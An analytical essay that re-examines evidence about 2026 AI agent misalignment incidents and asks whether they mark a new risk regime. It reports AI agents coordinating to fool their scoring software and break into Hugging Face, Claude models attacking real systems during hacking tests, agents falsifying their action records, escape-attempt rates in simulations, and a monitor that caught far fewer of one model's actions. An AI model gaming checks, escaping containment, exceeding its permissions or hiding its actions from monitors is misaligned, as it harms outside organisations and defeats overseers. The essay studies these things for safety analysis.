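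A constant error rate in the model would not have produced the rise. If the model wrongly accepted one flagged post in 1,000, about 31 of the incidents in the first month and 53 in the last would be false. Real incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold, so the errors would have made the proportional increase look smaller than it was.

The bigger gap is that the study doesn't measure exposure, meaning how much people used agents. If the 1.7-fold rise in flagged posts came entirely from a greater willingness to post, a 2.9-fold rise in agent use would explain the rest of the increase in incidents with no change in the harm rate. That is fast growth for four months. At fivefold a year, ChatGPT messages would have grown only 1.7-fold in that time. But agents started from a much smaller base, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A launch can raise the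 incident count even if the new model is no worse than the old one, because it brings new users, harder tasks and people eager to post what the product did.

The quality of the posts may also have changed. Nearly three-quarters of the incidents (516 of 698) scored 5, the lowest passing score. The score depends partly on how good the evidence is, so if users began to post fuller screenshots, many reports that would once have scored 4 would now score 5.

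The researchers tested the rise by comparing the 32 days of the first month with the 32 days of the last. A random day from the last month had more incidents than a random day from the first about 99% of the time, which gave a p-value of about 5 × 10⁻¹². But this test treats each day as independent, and days in the same month share products, news and users. If incidents came in eight-day waves, each month would contain only four independent periods. Even if each of the four later periods had more incidents than any of the four earlier ones, the p-value would be about 0.03.

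Only 30 of the 698 incidents scored 7 or more, so most of the rise must have come from weaker cases. None scored 9, and only one scored 8. In that incident, an agent submitted a change to matplotlib, a widely used programming library. When the maintainer, Scott Shambaugh, rejected the change, the agent wrote and published a blog post shaming him. The agent's owner later shared its instructions, which did not call for anything like this.

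The study is therefore good evidence that recorded incidents rose faster than discussion of them. It offers only weak evidence about whether agents schemed more often per task, and it can't show whether severe cases became a larger share of incidents.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit software flaws when some of the agents attacked Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs what the agents did. The three investigators came from METR and Redwood Research, which study AI risks, and spent six days at OpenAI's offices.

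OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents and meant to keep each one isolated. Some were mistakenly given impossible tasks. About 1,200 agents, many of them with impossible tasks, posted more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that one agent had set up. Much of the discussion was about how to fool the software that scored their work. About 700 agents joined the attack on Hugging Face, apparently to learn how the scoring worked.

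The breach counts as one event in any calculation that assumes independence, because the 700 agents did not act independently. They read the same messages, and many took assignments that came directly or indirectly from one agent acting as a coordinator. The number of agents matters more for severity, because together they achieved things that none could have achieved alone.

Some of these figures are approximate. The investigators had more than a thousand very long transcripts and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

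Hugging Face reported the attack to the police before it knew that OpenAI's models were responsible, according to *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026). Booth calls the breach serious but says its immediate consequences were limited.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* explains that the company first saw the breach mainly as a security problem. It later concluded that the cause was misalignment, meaning that the models had pursued their tasks in ways their developers did not intend. A count of misalignment incidents made in July would therefore have left out the largest one.

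### What the look-back searches found

The three incidents in Anthropic's first look-back search gave a rate of about one in 47,000 test runs, but with so few incidents the 95% interval extends from about one in 228,000 to one in 16,000. The rate also depends on whether it counts incidents or runs. One incident consisted of four runs that attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted six runs in all, a rate of one in 23,500.

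This search missed the fourth incident, which happened in January 2026, when an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems during a hacking test. Anthropic discovered it in August while collecting transcripts for METR. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including training runs and many tests unrelated to hacking. Software picked out 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

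Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million, a rate more than 2,500 times lower than the first estimate. Claude had not become 2,500 times safer; most of the added transcripts probably came from runs with little or no chance of breaking into a real system, so they increased the denominator without adding much information about the risk. A better denominator would be the number of hacking tests in which the model had a working internet connection.

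AISI reported a separate incident on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Claude Mythos 5 took a series of unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's hacking tests.

OpenAI began to report misalignment more systematically on 16 September, when it published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which covers how the company will track, investigate and disclose such cases. The framework came with six reports about behaviour from the previous six months. According to *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026), the cases involved models hiding mistakes and making up data. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) reported that OpenAI was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety issues.

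Both changes raise the reporting probability, so a rise in OpenAI's disclosures in 2027 need not mean more misbehaviour.

Ten days after the framework appeared, Mills (2026) reported in Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of incidents. The incidents included failed attempts and some tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, and most had caused no known real-world harm. But OpenAI had recently disclosed that its agents harmed outsiders by leaking 53 images from ChatGPT users and breaching an Australian government website.

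Anthropic's total of four and Mills's tens of thousands are compatible because Anthropic's covers only break-ins at real organisations, while Mills's covers any step that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Companies also do hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. Opus 5.5 tried to escape in 1.5% of test runs in which the task was otherwise impossible, and at that rate a million such runs would produce 15,000 escape attempts.

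Mills treats the number as a sign that the problem is orders of magnitude more complex than the public knows. The number does show how much activity had gone undisclosed, but showing a trend would require a total for earlier models, based on the same definition and an equally thorough search.

### When the incidents happened

The disclosures came close together, which made it look as if agents had suddenly begun to misbehave in the summer of 2026. The events themselves were more spread out:

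| Incident | When it happened | When the developer or tester disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 breaks into outside systems | January 2026 | Early September |
| Three other incidents with Claude models | From April 2026 | 30 July |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | July 2026 | 21 July |
| Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in AISI's test | By early August 2026 | 4 August |
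| Six cases in OpenAI's first misalignment reports | In the six months to mid-September 2026 | 16 September |

A chart of these twelve cases by disclosure date would show none in the first half of 2026 and all of them in the next three months. A changepoint test would put a break in July, when companies started looking for such cases. By then, the January case had gone unnoticed for about six months.

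Correcting the dates doesn't show that the harm rate stayed level. Anthropic has run hacking tests since February 2025, and the earliest incident it has found happened in January 2026. Earlier models may not have attacked real systems, or they may have had fewer chances to. At a rate of one incident in 47,000 runs, there would be a 37% chance of finding none in 47,000 earlier runs.

### The case for a one-off

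Some people at OpenAI see the Hugging Face breach as a one-off, Mills reports. They expect later incidents to be less severe because controls have improved and the test was unusual. Their argument depends on the conditions under which the models ran, which differed between the three groups of cases:

| | OpenAI's Hugging Face breach | Anthropic's four incidents | AISI's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual safeguards | Off | Off | Off |
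| Internet access | The agents broke out | Left open by mistake | Given deliberately |
| Models | Mainly an unreleased research model | Opus 4.7, Mythos 5, an early Opus 4.6 and a research model | Mythos 5 |

All of these incidents happened without safeguards in place. According to Carrier Management (2026), OpenAI explained this by saying that the models were supposed to stay in an isolated environment. Anthropic later found that its products' filters against hacking would have blocked all of its first three incidents, and that a separate safeguard for unattended programming would have blocked two.

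The incidents are therefore weak evidence about the danger to users of released products, but better evidence about the danger from testing. Developers remove safeguards from new models to measure what the models can do, so every generation will be tested without them.

Faulty test environments explain less than they first seemed to. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The instructions had told Claude it had no internet access, so it arguably had reason to treat the systems it found as part of the exercise.

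By September, Anthropic had become more critical of its models, concluding that they had played down considerable evidence that they were on the real internet. When researchers replayed parts of Mythos 5's run and made it clearer that the systems were real, the model was more likely to acknowledge possible harm but kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic still believes that proper isolation would have prevented its four incidents, and it is probably right. That explanation doesn't apply to the other two cases, because OpenAI intended to isolate its agents but they got out, and AISI chose to give Mythos 5 internet access.

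The unreleased model is the weakest part of the argument. It was the main cause of the Hugging Face breach, but Anthropic counts Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 among its production models. An unreleased model may also be an early form of the next product. According to the newsletter thezvi, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the journalist Alex Heath that the company's unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment". OpenAI paused some of its training while it worked on safeguards. If that work succeeds, the rate of such incidents may fall again, and the summer of 2026 will look like a temporary rise.

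### The case for a new regime

Models from two leading developers broke into outside organisations within a few months, which may suggest that the risk has changed, but there are few independent cases. One outside partner built all the tests behind Anthropic's four incidents, and The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* treats them as one problem in the supply chain for tests. Counting them as one leaves three cases, and Mythos 5 was involved in two of those.

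When only OpenAI and Anthropic had made disclosures, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler similarly judged that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern, though they showed that the risk was no longer hypothetical. AISI's case strengthens the evidence somewhat but does not involve a third developer.

OpenAI's incident and several of Anthropic's also followed a similar pattern, in which agents that could not complete a task as intended tried another way and ended up attacking outsiders. Anthropic tested one possible cause in a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of eight production models attacked the simulated company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had trained to be more willing to cheat for a high score did so in 38% of runs (interval about 26% to 52%).

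That experiment makes a shared cause plausible, because other developers can also reward cheating by accident, but it doesn't show that the cause is new. Anthropic had seen milder versions of the same behaviour in earlier models, such as Claude Mythos Preview searching for users' login details without permission. The company concluded that the incidents were not a new kind of misalignment, but that they had changed its view of how severe the consequences could be. This conclusion fits a misjudged baseline better than a new regime.

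The most persuasive evidence for a new regime is that AI agents have become better at hacking, so a failure of containment can now do more damage. OpenAI's agents escaped through a previously unknown flaw, and models from early 2025 were much weaker hackers in AISI's tests. The Anthropic break-ins add little evidence of this improvement because they needed only basic techniques.

Coordination may be a new mechanism too. OpenAI's agents divided work over several days, and some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group. They also looked into altering the records of their actions, and Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. In Anthropic's incidents, each Claude model worked alone and did not try to hide what it did.

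Cotra, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face breach a major warning shot and thought it might be the last one. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that some researchers think better security alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both judgments are plausible, but they are forecasts, and only one case of coordination on this scale is known.

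The evidence for a change in how much damage a failure can do is stronger than the evidence for a change in how often agents misbehave. But the evidence on damage comes mostly from capability tests and one large event, rather than from a series of losses that could be used to compare severity distributions.

### Older and newer models in the same test

Anthropic has made the best direct comparison so far. It tested eight of its models in simulations based on the 2026 incidents. In one, the model had a hacking task it could not solve within the rules. In another, it had an ordinary technical task it could not finish without testing or crossing the limits of its environment.

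| Model | Runs with a severely harmful action in the hacking task | Runs with an escape attempt in the ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Mythos 5 had a much higher rate of harmful behavior than the other models in the hacking task, but the rate fell again in later models. A new regime requires a lasting change, so Mythos 5 looks more like a single bad model than the start of a new regime. Anthropic also describes Mythos 5 as the model most likely to attempt an escape, although Sonnet 4.6 ranks higher in Anthropic's own chart.

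One plausible reason it was bad is that Anthropic had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible. Anthropic left them out partly because it suspected they made the model lazy, and it now calls that decision a mistake. In a later experiment, a version of the model trained with more of these exercises was less likely to explain away evidence that it should stop.

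Whether the newest models are safer than the oldest depends on the test. From Opus 4.6 to Mythos 5.1, escape attempts fell from 56% to zero, but severely harmful actions in the hacking task rose from 21% to 33%. If each model had 150 runs, a 12-point gap would occur by chance about 2% of the time. This is weak evidence of a real increase because the table allows 28 pairwise comparisons of models.

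Anthropic also replayed decision points from the real incidents. Opus 5 declined to proceed every time at the point where Mythos 5 had committed to an attack, but it almost always went ahead at a decision point from the research model's run. Opus 4.6 declined there about 85% of the time.

Like other red-team results, these percentages are not rates of real incidents. The environments were simulations, as the models often suspected. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions only when they had stated that the situation was not real. They might behave better or worse in a real system.

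### A comparison that could settle the dispute

An analyst could settle whether agents entered a new risk regime by running the same detector on the logs of older and newer models and publishing the number of comparable runs for each. The runs would need similar tasks, internet access and safeguards, or the analyst would have to group them by these conditions and compare older and newer models within each group.

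Suppose the detector looks for attempts to enter systems outside the exercise and finds these numbers:

| | Comparable runs | Attempts found | Attempts per 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older models | 200,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Newer models | 300,000 | 150 | 5 |

If nothing had changed, the newer models would account for about 114 of the 190 attempts, with a standard deviation of about 7 if attempts are independent. Under that assumption, the actual figure of 150 would be strong evidence of a higher rate. The higher rate would be a new regime if it continued in the next few models, but not if it came from one model and then fell.

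Attempted break-ins are more useful than successful ones for detecting a change in risk because there are more of them. If the starting rate is one successful break-in per 47,000 runs, an analyst would need about 850,000 comparable runs from each generation to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. The analyst should still report successful break-ins separately, since harmless attempts can increase without an increase in serious harm.

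The detector also has to work equally well on every model. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during its attack, but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Someone who relied on that monitor could have found the older model's incident, missed the newer one's and concluded that the danger had fallen. When the monitor was given Mythos 5's actions and their results without the model's written reasoning, it flagged about half of the actions too. Before searching the logs, an analyst could plant known incidents from each model among ordinary runs and measure how many the detector catches.

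The agreement Anthropic announced with METR in September 2026 covers transcripts from outside the periods when Anthropic's incidents occurred, so an outside group may be able to make part of this comparison. Similar access at OpenAI would show whether its rate had changed as well.
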